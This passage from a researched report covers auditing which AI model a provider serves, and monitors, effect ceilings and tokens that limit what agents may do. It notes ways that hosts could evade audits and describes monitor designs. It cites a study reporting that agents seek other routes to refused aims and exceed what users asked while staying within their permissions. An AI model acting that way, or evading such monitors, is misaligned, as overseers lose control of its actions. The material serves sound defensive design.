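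### Statistical tests on the replies

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (April 2025) tested the methods then available to someone who sees only a model's replies. They trained classifiers to distinguish four open models from their quantised versions, with 10,000 training samples per version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In an earlier study, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at distinguishing models from different families.

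They also tried model equality testing, which compares a batch of replies from the suspect service with a batch from a trusted copy. The auditor counts how often two replies have the same word piece in the same position, and checks whether replies from the same batch match more closely than replies from different batches. Shuffling the replies between batches shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. For smaller models, the test detected a quantised version less than 20% of the time, even when that version wrote every reply. The test did better on larger models, except when the quantised version wrote only 20% of the replies. In that case, it flagged the service about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one.

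Checking for identical replies also failed. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on their own machines, turned off random sampling, and compared the replies to 100 prompts with those from commercial services offering the same models. None matched exactly, probably because of hardware and software differences. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word piece, gave a stronger signal. But they also varied between machines, and some providers, including Anthropic, didn't offer them in March 2025.

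### Partial substitution and API-TAIL

Suppose an auditor sends 200 requests and the host answers 20 of them with a cheaper model. The other 180 replies are genuine, so the batch looks only slightly unusual. An honest host can make the batch look about as unusual by raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random), discouraging repetition or adding its own system prompt, because these settings change all 200 replies a little. A strict test will therefore wrongly flag honest hosts, while a test loose enough to pass every honest setting may miss the 20 substituted replies.

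Zhang and colleagues' test, IRIS, prompts a model for random numbers, because models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. When they compared providers serving the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level GPU code. IRIS can therefore flag a host that is running the right model in a different way.

Haocheng Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two cases. Honest settings tend to shift the whole batch, whereas a substitute adds individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. Their test requires a copy of the claimed model, which the auditor uses to measure how surprising each word piece in a reply is. The surprisal of a word piece is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The auditor adds these up and compares the total with what the model's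 own replies would produce:

```
z = (total surprisal - expected surprisal) / standard deviation
```

A genuine reply typically has a z score near 0. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that makes the batch's z scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of any shift common to all the replies. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are too many.

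To decide how many replies are too many, Mei and colleagues simulated honest hosts with 16 to 19 different settings. For each setting, they found the count that an honest batch would exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. The limit was between five and eight replies out of 200 in their four test set-ups.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Across 26 ordinary honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Adapted versions of two older tests, including model equality testing, had no success at the 10% substitution rate once the researchers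 had set them to tolerate the same honest settings.

The detection rate depends heavily on the substitute. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and 10% substitution.

| Substitute | Replies of up to 30 word pieces | Replies of up to 400 word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 73% | 100% |
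| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

For short replies, doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate in the fourth row from 33% to 62%. More requests barely helped with longer replies from the developer's platform. Even when the old release wrote a quarter of those replies, the test detected it at most 7% of the time. This is a serious weakness for an operator who wants to know whether a host is still using last year's version.

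False alarms also depend on whether the auditor has anticipated the settings that honest hosts use. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their simulations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time on short replies. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, it also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt.

### Closed models and long conversations

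API-TAIL can't check Claude or GPT models, because it needs the model's weights. A company that buys these models through a reseller can instead compare the reseller's replies with those from the official service. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 cases in which a cheaper model had completely replaced the advertised one, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been replaced. With so few of these comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

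Long conversations cause a different problem, because a model tends to imitate the style of the replies already in the conversation. Tian's classifier detected DeepSeek standing in for Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written every reply, but only 72% when it took over from Sonnet halfway through. For Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Long conversations can also cause false alarms. A test based on random numbers, with reference answers from new conversations, wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long ones.

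In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the auditor gives the official model the same history by sending the conversation so far to the official service four times at each turn. A classifier then ranks the reseller's reply and the four official ones by how closely each resembles the claimed model's writing. An honest reseller's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. Coming last once is therefore weak evidence against the reseller, so the auditor combines the ranks from several turns.

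After four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The test uses ordinary conversation, so a reseller can't easily spot it. By contrast, a simple classifier recognised 98% of several common types of test question, so a dishonest reseller could send those questions to the genuine model. LINEUP is less proven for agents, because Tian's small trial with agent-style prompts never ran the tools.

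None of these comparisons with an official service can show that the service itself has changed its model, because the reference replies would change too. The company could compare new replies with saved ones, but this risks false alarms. In an earlier run, Tian used reference replies collected two to four days after the ones under test, and LINEUP wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations.

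### Replaying a recorded request

Zhou proposes rerunning past requests to check whether the model declared in an agent's certificate answered them. The company records each input with the model version, the settings and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Later, an auditor runs the declared model on the same input and compares the new reply with the original. The match score is the number of positions where both replies have the same character, divided by the length of the longer reply, so identical replies score 1. The certificate specifies in advance whether replies must be identical or only similar. If it specifies neither, the check is inconclusive.

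A run of successful checks limits how often a substitute could have answered differently. Suppose a share *p* of the agent's requests would fail the check. One randomly chosen request then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent requests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is below a small number α, such as 1%, a perfect run would be very surprising, and the auditor can rule out that value of *p*. The largest value the auditor can't rule out comes from setting the two equal:

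```
(1 - p)^n = α
    1 - p = α^(1/n)
        p = 1 - α^(1/n)
```

Zhou calls the failure limit ε and writes the result as ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of passed checks. At 99% confidence, α is 0.01, so 50 passed checks give a limit of 8.8% (Zhou prints 8.9%) and 200 give 2.3%. A limit below 1% requires 459 passed checks. If the invoice agent had passed 50 checks, up to 88 of every 1,000 invoices could still have received replies that would fail the check.

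The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the requests independently from the agent's real work. Fifty versions of one simple invoice would reveal little about how the agent handles reminder letters. It also assumes that the server can't detect an audit and run the genuine model only then. The company can meet both conditions by choosing requests at random after the server has answered them. But someone other than the provider should control the rerun, since a dishonest provider could run the same substitute model twice and get a perfect match.

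A high match score can also hide an important difference. In a payment request of 200 characters, changing 1,940 euros to 9,140 alters two characters and gives a score of 0.99. That is above the 0.98 threshold Zhou suggests for agents that write code. For payments, the company should compare the amount and account number separately.

### Reproducibility

Replay depends on the genuine model giving nearly the same answer twice. Zhou tested this on nine models from seven providers, with the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. Average match scores between repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, with GPT-4.1 at 0.617. Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average. An auditor could therefore rerun Haiku 4.5 with some confidence, but a rerun of the genuine Kimi K2.5 differs from the original answer almost as much as another model's answer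 would.

Lowering the pass mark doesn't solve this. Zhou suggests 0.10 for prose, which is below the average score for different models, so many substitutes would pass. The best single mark across all nine models was 0.146, and at that mark the rates of missed substitutes and false alarms still add up to about 43%.

The bound also applies only if every check passes. If an honest provider's reruns failed 5% of the time, it would have about an 8% chance of passing 50 checks in a row.

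In Zhou's tests, replay worked much better on deliberately altered models. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three small open models, and replay detected the altered versions about 99% of the time with ten checks. Zhou warns that more sophisticated alterations might be harder to detect.

Replay may be harder with current models. The three models in Zhou's study that reason at length before answering were among the four least reproducible, and Tian couldn't turn reasoning off in Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. The auditor also needs the same model version, so once a provider retires a snapshot, the company may be unable to check its old payments.

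### Evidence from the hardware

A provider can offer more direct evidence if it runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement about the software it loaded, a process called remote attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how an outsider can use it:

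1. As the software starts, the hardware measures it by computing a hash of its code and configuration.
2. The customer sends a new random number, called a nonce, which the hardware includes in its statement. This stops the provider from reusing an old statement.
3. The hardware signs the statement, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
4. The customer compares the measurement with a reference value for the approved software.

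If the measurement covers only the server program, the provider could load different weights into it. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured software contains the expected hashes of the model files and loads only files that match them. For secret weights, *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a method in which a published server program hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the signed statement. A customer could then tell that an alias had moved to a model with different weights, without seeing the weights.

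### What an attestation proves

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to prove that an agent ran a particular guardrail, a program that checks for problems such as unsafe content. The hardware measures the guardrail and the code around it. For each reply, it also signs a hash of the user's request and the agent's answer, which ties the proof to that exchange. The system detected every simulated attack, including 100 altered replies and ten changes to the guardrail's code. Replies took 34% longer to produce on average, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

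But the agent in this test used GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The attestation could prove which program had called the API, but not which model had answered. The developer's private agent also loads after the measurement, so its system prompt could change without affecting the proof. Jin and colleagues warn against treating their system as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes; one they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.

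*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protected environment that runs a safety test on a model and signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, the environment checks that it has the same model and signs a record linking the model, the test result, the prompt and the reply. This would give an investigator good evidence of which weights produced a particular answer, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right or that the safety test was a good one.

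Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 word pieces, compared with $0.12 for an uncompressed version on an unprotected GPU. Protection adds much less overhead on GPUs. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an Nvidia H100, protection reduced its output by 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protection didn't extend across several GPUs, which large models need. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remove that limit by encrypting the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

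Customers still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack some of these protected environments. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that the storage, APIs and tools agents depend on are often partly or wholly outside the protected environments. They found no widely established framework that covers a whole agent.

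### What providers offer

Some companies already sell attested models. Cohere, which supplies language models to businesses, lets customers of its Model Vault Encrypted service check the hardware and software before they send any data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that every reply also comes with a certificate that the customer's software can check. The list of published measurements covers the firmware, operating system and inference software but doesn't specifically mention the model's weights, so a customer would need to confirm that the software accepts only one set of weights. Bicakci also describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which versions of the model and system prompt it has approved.

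The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta run similar systems to protect users' privacy, and speculates that OpenAI and Anthropic are building them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a system but doesn't offer one to API customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announces storage encrypted with keys that customers control, which protects their data but doesn't prove which model answered. If the invoice agent runs on a model rented directly from either company, the operator still relies mainly on that company to say which model answered.

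| Check | What it can detect | Cost | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | A host that sends some requests to another model, though it often misses the previous release | 200 requests, under $0.16 in API charges and 2–8 minutes on a GPU | None from the host, but the developer must have published the weights |
| LINEUP | A reseller that switches to another model, even partway through a conversation | 16 extra requests for four turns, about $0.45 for Sonnet 5.5 | None from the reseller, but the official service must still offer the model |
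| Replay | Recorded replies that the declared model would probably not have written, if that model is reproducible | One rerun for each reply checked | The provider must keep the same version available, and fixed settings help |
| Hardware attestation | Unapproved software, and different weights if the signed statement covers them | From under 3% to 15% less output in one GPU test | The provider must use suitable hardware, and someone must publish trustworthy reference values |

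## When a permission should survive a change

Suppose one of these checks shows that the invoice agent's model has changed. The company still has to decide whether the finance director's approval covers the agent it now has. Zhang and Zhang, whose July 2026 paper gave the earlier example of a coding agent with an altered memory, call this the problem of authorisation continuity. They separate three questions:

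- Does the grant survive the change?
- If so, how much authority should the agent have now?
- What can the agent never do under this grant, whatever happens?

The invoice agent's token restricts it to a list of payees and a maximum of 5,000 euros per payment. The token contains nothing that would help a service decide whether the permission should survive a change to the agent.

### The transition envelope and the effect ceiling

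In Zhang and Zhang's design, the person who issues a grant fixes three things at the start. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the grant can ever allow. The initial authority is the part of B that the agent can use straight away. The transition envelope is the list of changes that the grant can survive. The invoice agent's grant might look like this:

```
ceiling B:     read the invoice inbox; draft payments;
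               pay approved suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each time
active first:  read the invoice inbox; draft payments
to start paying:
               a purchase order that matches the invoice
envelope:      corrected wording in the system prompt;
               a newer version of the same provider's model;
               new notes on suppliers;
               moving from drafting a payment to sending it
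```

A monitor, a program outside the agent's control, checks each action before it takes effect and records every change since the grant began. If any of these changes is outside the envelope, the set of changes the grant can survive, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, meaning one whose effects the grant controls. Switching back to the old model would not restore the grant, because changes count even if they are later reversed.

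While the grant is alive, the software running the agent can propose a new level of authority. It can always propose less. If it proposes more, or a different kind of authority, the agent must first meet a condition in the grant, such as finding the purchase order. The monitor then works out the active authority, P:

```
P = P_proposed ∩ B
```

The symbol ∩ means the items that both sets contain. If the proposal includes refunds and payments of up to 8,000 euros, P includes payments of up to 5,000 euros but not refunds. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

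The monitor allows an action if the grant is still in force and P covers everything the action requests. A grant can also limit the number of actions or require each one to serve a stated goal. Checking whether an action serves the goal is harder because it requires interpreting what the user wanted, and a strict check will sometimes block legitimate work.

### Two changes to the invoice agent

Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a model from another provider. The tools, payee list and payment limit stay the same, so every payment the agent could make is still within B, and a system that checked only effects would let it continue. But the envelope covers only newer versions of the same provider's model, so the monitor suspends the grant. The finance director can then issue a new one, perhaps after testing the new model on old invoices.

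The example envelope is less clear about Monday's switch to a cheaper model if both models came from the same provider. A cheaper model may not count as a "newer version", and the earlier comparison of 27 models showed how much two models from one company can differ. The finance director would do better to name the acceptable models or the tests a replacement must pass.

An agent that hasn't changed may also need different authority for its next step. After drafting a payment to supplier 112, the invoice agent has to send it. Its model, prompt, tools and memory haven't changed, but it now needs authority to move money, and its mistakes are harder to undo. The example envelope includes this step, so the grant survives, but the agent still can't pay until it has found a matching purchase order.

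Zhang and Zhang prove this point with a coding agent that goes from testing code to publishing it. They also show that a change can reduce the authority a task needs, for instance when a local check replaces an online one. Sometimes the task needs different authority, neither more nor less, such as when an agent that used to read a local password file has to call an outside service instead.

### Why changes to the agent cannot widen the grant

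Zhang and Zhang's main theorem gives conditions under which no change to an agent can lead to an effect outside the ceiling. It uses two sets. Req(a) contains the effects that action *a* requests, as verified by the monitor. Eff(S, a) contains the effects *a* actually has when the agent is in state S, which includes its configuration and the stage of its task. The symbol ⊆ means that the set on its right contains everything in the set on its left. The theorem has four premises:

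- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- Whenever the monitor admits an action, Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), so the action does nothing beyond what it requested.
- All authority in use, including any that the agent passes to other agents, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

To prove the theorem, take any protected effect. By the premise that all such effects pass through the monitor, it came from some action *a* that the monitor admitted. The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) ⊆ P. Since P is the overlap between the proposal and B, P ⊆ B. Together these give:

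```
Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B
```

The effect is therefore within B. The same reasoning applies to authority the agent has passed on, because that authority is also within a ceiling the user issued.

The proof doesn't depend on which model chose the action. This matters for rented models, because a provider may make changes that the monitor can't detect. The monitor would then fail to suspend the grant when it should, but the limit of 5,000 euros would still hold. An operator who can't check the model can therefore rely more on the limit than on the monitor.

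Changes to tools can break the theorem's premises. When postmark-mcp began secretly copying emails, an agent's request to send one email had an effect the request didn't include. Zhang and Zhang show that if the monitor has outdated information about an agent's tools, any number of effects can fall outside the ceiling, even when the monitor applies its rules correctly.

A lot can also go wrong without the agent exceeding the ceiling, which would have allowed the duplicate payment. The theorem doesn't rule out leaks either. An agent with separate permissions to read a confidential contract and to email a supplier could email the contract's terms to that supplier.

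### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang describe six classes of change that can make a grant out of date. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Class | Example | Why the grant may be out of date | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, an edited prompt or updated memory | The agent may choose its actions differently | Test the agent again, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
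| Capability | A refund tool, or new code behind an existing tool | The agent may be able to cause new effects | Recalculate its authority, then reduce it or request a new grant |
| Delegation | A helper agent that chases missing invoices | Nobody has evaluated the helper | Give the helper only the authority its task needs |
| Task or phase | Moving from drafting payments to sending them | Mistakes have larger or less reversible consequences | Set separate authority for each phase |
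| Trust context | A supplier's email becomes a lasting rule in memory | A stranger may be influencing the agent | Record where the rule came from, and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off logging or an approval step | A safeguard behind the original approval has gone | Stop, and allow changes to safeguards only from outside the agent |

The classes of change overlap. For example, a supplier's email that becomes a rule changes both the trust context and the control state. No class of change automatically ends a grant. A change to memory matters if the new content can influence later protected actions. The grant may be unaffected if the invoice agent reads an email once to answer a question, but if the agent saves an instruction from that email for future use, the company should treat this as a change to the agent.

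Checking changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Adding a software library and editing a settings file might each be acceptable, but together they could open a network connection that nobody approved. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main problem their model leaves open. They recommend that a cautious monitor also estimate, before each action, everything the agent could now do. The estimate has to err on the high side, so the monitor will block some harmless work.

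### Simpler rules

Many existing systems use simpler rules. The table compares four of them with the example grant.

| Rule | Typo corrected in the prompt | Model from a new provider | Refund tool added | Move from drafting to sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for the session | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Approval of every action | A person decides at the next action | A person decides at the next action | A person decides at the next action | A person decides |
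| Exact hash of the agent | Stops | Stops | Stops | Continues, unless the hash also covers the task phase |
| Tool manifest check | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Example envelope and ceiling | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues, but paying requires a purchase order |

Granting full access for a session gives the company no protection if the agent changes, while requiring an exact hash match stops the agent even when a change is harmless. A manifest check can have both problems, because it can miss new code in a remote tool, as Zhou's certificate can, and it can also stop the agent over a new version that adds no new behavior.

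Even if a person approves every action, which seems the most careful option, they need to know what has changed. Suppose a finance director gets a request to approve a payment of 1,940 euros to supplier 112. If the request doesn't mention that the agent has a new model, the director has little reason to look more closely than last time.

The envelope avoids some of these problems because it can treat each kind of change differently, but someone has to write it in advance and keep the monitor's information about the agent up to date.

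### What a good record can earn

Companies often give employees more authority after months of good work, and some published frameworks recommend the same for agents. Suppose the invoice agent can at first pay up to 500 euros at a time, and this limit rises to 5,000 after 200 correct payments. Zhang and Zhang would not object to this if the finance director had set B at 5,000 from the beginning, but they would object if another 200 correct payments could raise B to 50,000.

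One reason is that paying 200 genuine invoices correctly shows that the agent is competent, but not that it would reject a false one. The agent also helps to produce its own record, so anyone who can influence the agent may be able to get it more authority. A fraudulent supplier could send 200 small, genuine invoices and then a large false one.

Zhang and Zhang describe how to put an upper bound on the authority an agent could gain in this way. Their method starts with the agent's initial authority and adds any further authority for which the agent could produce the required evidence using only the authority it already has. This step is repeated until there is nothing left to add.

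If the agent can produce all the evidence itself, the result equals B. The company should then plan for false payments of 5,000 euros from the first day, even while the active limit is 500. If a good record could also raise the ceiling, the company would have to plan for the highest ceiling the agent could reach.

A low starting limit is still useful because it reduces losses from ordinary mistakes. To reduce the worst-case loss as well, the company needs evidence that the agent can't produce, such as the finance director's signature or a staff audit that compares payments with bank statements.

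Authority also tends to rise to the ceiling, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the limit back down. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This takes no human effort, but the agent could regain the permission the same way it first earned it, so the worst case doesn't improve.

### Measurements still to make

The paper is entirely theoretical and measures nothing. Its proposal for a first experiment is to repeat the same tasks while making controlled changes to the agent, and record four things:

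- how often an old grant remains in force after a change
- how often an action after the change has effects outside the original set
- how often a harmless change suspends the grant unnecessarily
- how often users have to approve the agent again

An experiment would need to report these together, because a company could eliminate unnecessary suspensions by putting every possible change in the envelope, but would then lose the protection. Zhang and Zhang also don't offer a general method for choosing B, which needs to be low enough to give a meaningful guarantee but high enough to avoid interrupting useful work.

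### Revocation and the four states of an agent

Surapani and colleagues also call for revoking credentials when a task ends, a workflow is cancelled, a tool is removed, an unusual pattern of calls appears, or a prompt injection is detected. Removing a tool matters because the credential could still carry rights that the agent no longer needs.

Under their list, any change of model or prompt is a trigger, so a corrected typo counts the same as a rewritten payment rule. Applied literally, the list would interrupt the invoice agent far more often than Zhang and Zhang's envelope would. The company can combine the two by using the list to decide when to check a grant and the envelope to decide whether to suspend it.

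Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity, to keep revocation separate from deletion: registered, active, suspended and retired. If the company deleted `invoice-agent` after the duplicate payment, it might lose the record of who owned the agent and which tools it could use. Suspending the agent would stop further payments while preserving that record for an investigator. The company could then reactivate the agent after a review, or retire it.

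Surapani and colleagues also recommend a new approval, or narrower permissions, when an agent's tools change. An agent approved to read a calendar might later gain access to email or payments without its developers writing any new code. The recommendation also applies when a tool's operator changes the tool's description.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals in deployed coding agents often outlast the task or session in which users gave them. These leftover approvals raised the success rate of attacks on three agents by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

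### Consent fatigue

Asking for approval more often would shorten how long each permission lasts, but it could lead to the careless approvals that NIST warned about. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of permission prompts for agents in which only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is small, so the true share of careful readers could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

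*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action went through under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the approval prompt didn't explain the action well enough for an informed decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

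Frequent approval of an agent's actions is poor evidence that the agent deserves more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. Several participants described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also tend to look for another way to do what they were refused, so refusing one action may not stop an agent from pursuing an aim the user dislikes.

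An agent can ask for permission less often if someone approves a boundary once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The sandbox works much like an effect ceiling, and its protection depends on whether someone set the boundary correctly.

ConLeash, the system tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, limits what each lasting permission covers. Its "Always Allow" might cover one project folder, whereas the ordinary version in the study covered everything the tool could do. Participants granted these limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting permissions in the ordinary version.

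Fewer approval prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that, in tests with simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But in a simulation of tired users, a policy that required prompts only for amounts and new payees had an attack success rate of 31% per session. Most of the successful attacks used actions the policy allowed without a prompt. These rates depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire, which the study didn't measure.

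In the same study, splitting a large payment into small ones always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one. The company could prevent this by limiting the total the invoice agent can pay each day, without asking the finance director to approve anything more.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical regulators already approve some software changes in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell a device in the United States can submit a plan for later changes with its application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again for each one. The FDA proposed such plans for AI-based devices in 2019, and a law of December 2022 added provisions on them for devices generally, according to the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024).

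FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, including how it will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate its performance. The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The guidance also recommends showing clearly which part of the protocol applies to each planned change. Its examples include software for monitoring patients, examining skin lesions and setting ventilators.

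The August 2025 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* keeps the three parts. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law. It also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Such a plan is close to a transition envelope with tests attached. The company could write one for the invoice agent. Its description might allow upgrading to a newer version of the current model. Its protocol might require the new version to process 1,000 saved invoices, including duplicates and reminder letters, without making a wrong payment that the old version avoided. Its impact assessment might identify duplicate payments as the main risk and require the payment service to reject repeated invoice numbers.

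The comparison is weaker where the company rents its model. A device manufacturer plans changes to its own product, but the company can't list everything a model provider might do. It can prepare tests for announced changes and run them during the notice period, but a protocol doesn't help with a change that nobody reports. The company also has no equivalent of the FDA reviewing its plan, so the managers who want a cheaper model may also decide which tests are sufficient.

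### Software updates and vehicle approval

Vehicles need type approval, an official confirmation that a type of vehicle meets the relevant requirements. A later software update could change the brakes or steering that the authority tested. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for these updates and came into force in January 2021.

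The regulation relies more on an approved process than on a list of future changes. The authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates, and the manufacturer uses that system to assess each update. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's vehicle approval authority, the VCA, says it audits the system and interviews the people involved.

When the manufacturer assesses an update, it has to consider whether the approval documents need new entries, whether the earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval. It must also record the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, any approval sought, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

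Asking whether old test results still apply would be a useful rule for agents. If the company tested the invoice agent with one model, those results tell it little about a different model, even when the prompt and tools are the same. Correcting a supplier's address in the prompt might leave most of the results valid. (EU law on AI has a related test, "substantial modification", which affects who is legally responsible for a changed system.)

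UN Regulation 156 also provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, that links a vehicle's software to its approval. The X stands for the number of the regulation the software must satisfy. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains that RX79SWIN covers the software relevant to approval under UN Regulation 79, on steering. An identifier like this could show an inspector which approved steering software a vehicle should have, without requiring a separate approval for every radio update.

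When a vehicle doesn't store these identifiers, the 2021 text requires the manufacturer to declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever they change. The versions must also be easy to read electronically, at least through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port.

The UN's vehicle forum has since adopted amendments to the identifier rules by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A later document on interpreting them proposes dropping the duty to declare every version change, because manufacturers would already declare versions for each regulation subject to updates.

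An operator could copy the idea by giving the invoice agent one identifier for the software that approves payments and another for the software that answers suppliers' questions. But the separation would be less reliable than in a car, where different control units can run the steering and the radio. If the invoice agent uses the same model for both jobs, replacing that model to improve the answers could also change which invoices the agent pays.

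## Passing authority along a chain of agents

A grant can list acceptable changes to the invoice agent, but the company has less control over other agents that do part of the work. Suppose the invoice agent starts handing each payment to a sub-agent run by an outside firm. The firm chooses the sub-agent's model and can replace that model without telling anyone. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can also have hidden prompts and separate memories and credentials. The company therefore knows little about the sub-agent but still has to limit what it can do.

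### Token exchange and earlier actors

If the invoice agent shared its token with the sub-agent, the payment service couldn't tell the two apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an OAuth extension that addresses this by letting a program trade one token for another at the authorisation server. The sub-agent presents a subject token, which identifies the account it is working for, and an actor token, which identifies the sub-agent. If the server's policy allows the exchange, the new token can identify both.

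The current actor appears in a field called `act`, and any earlier actors appear inside it, with the oldest at the deepest level. In simplified form, the sub-agent's token might look like this:

```
account:  accounts-payable
scope:    send payments
act:      payment-subagent
          act:  invoice-agent
```

If the sub-agent passed the job to a bank-transfer agent, that agent would become the current actor and the other two would each move down a level.

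A service must ignore this history when deciding whether to allow access, and consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only". An investigator could learn from the token that the payment came through the invoice agent, but the payment service couldn't refuse the payment for that reason.

If the company finds that someone has tampered with the invoice agent's prompt and revokes that agent's token, the sub-agent's token may still work, because the standard doesn't require a server to revoke it as well. Short token lifetimes help here too. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

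Some token exchange requests contain only a subject token. The new token then identifies only the account, so the payment service treats the sub-agent as the account holder. This is called impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) attributes gaps in accountability to impersonation and recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

The `act` field can hold more than an actor's identity, but the standard doesn't define an entry for the model, so even a complete chain would look the same after the model was swapped.

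Two proposed improvements are still drafts. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats for the chain, because the existing standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating it. Some formats disclose every actor, and others disclose only some. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors and classify them by entity type.

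Ensuring that authority shrinks at each step in the chain is also difficult. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software can't reliably detect a step that widens them.

### Narrowing a token with macaroons

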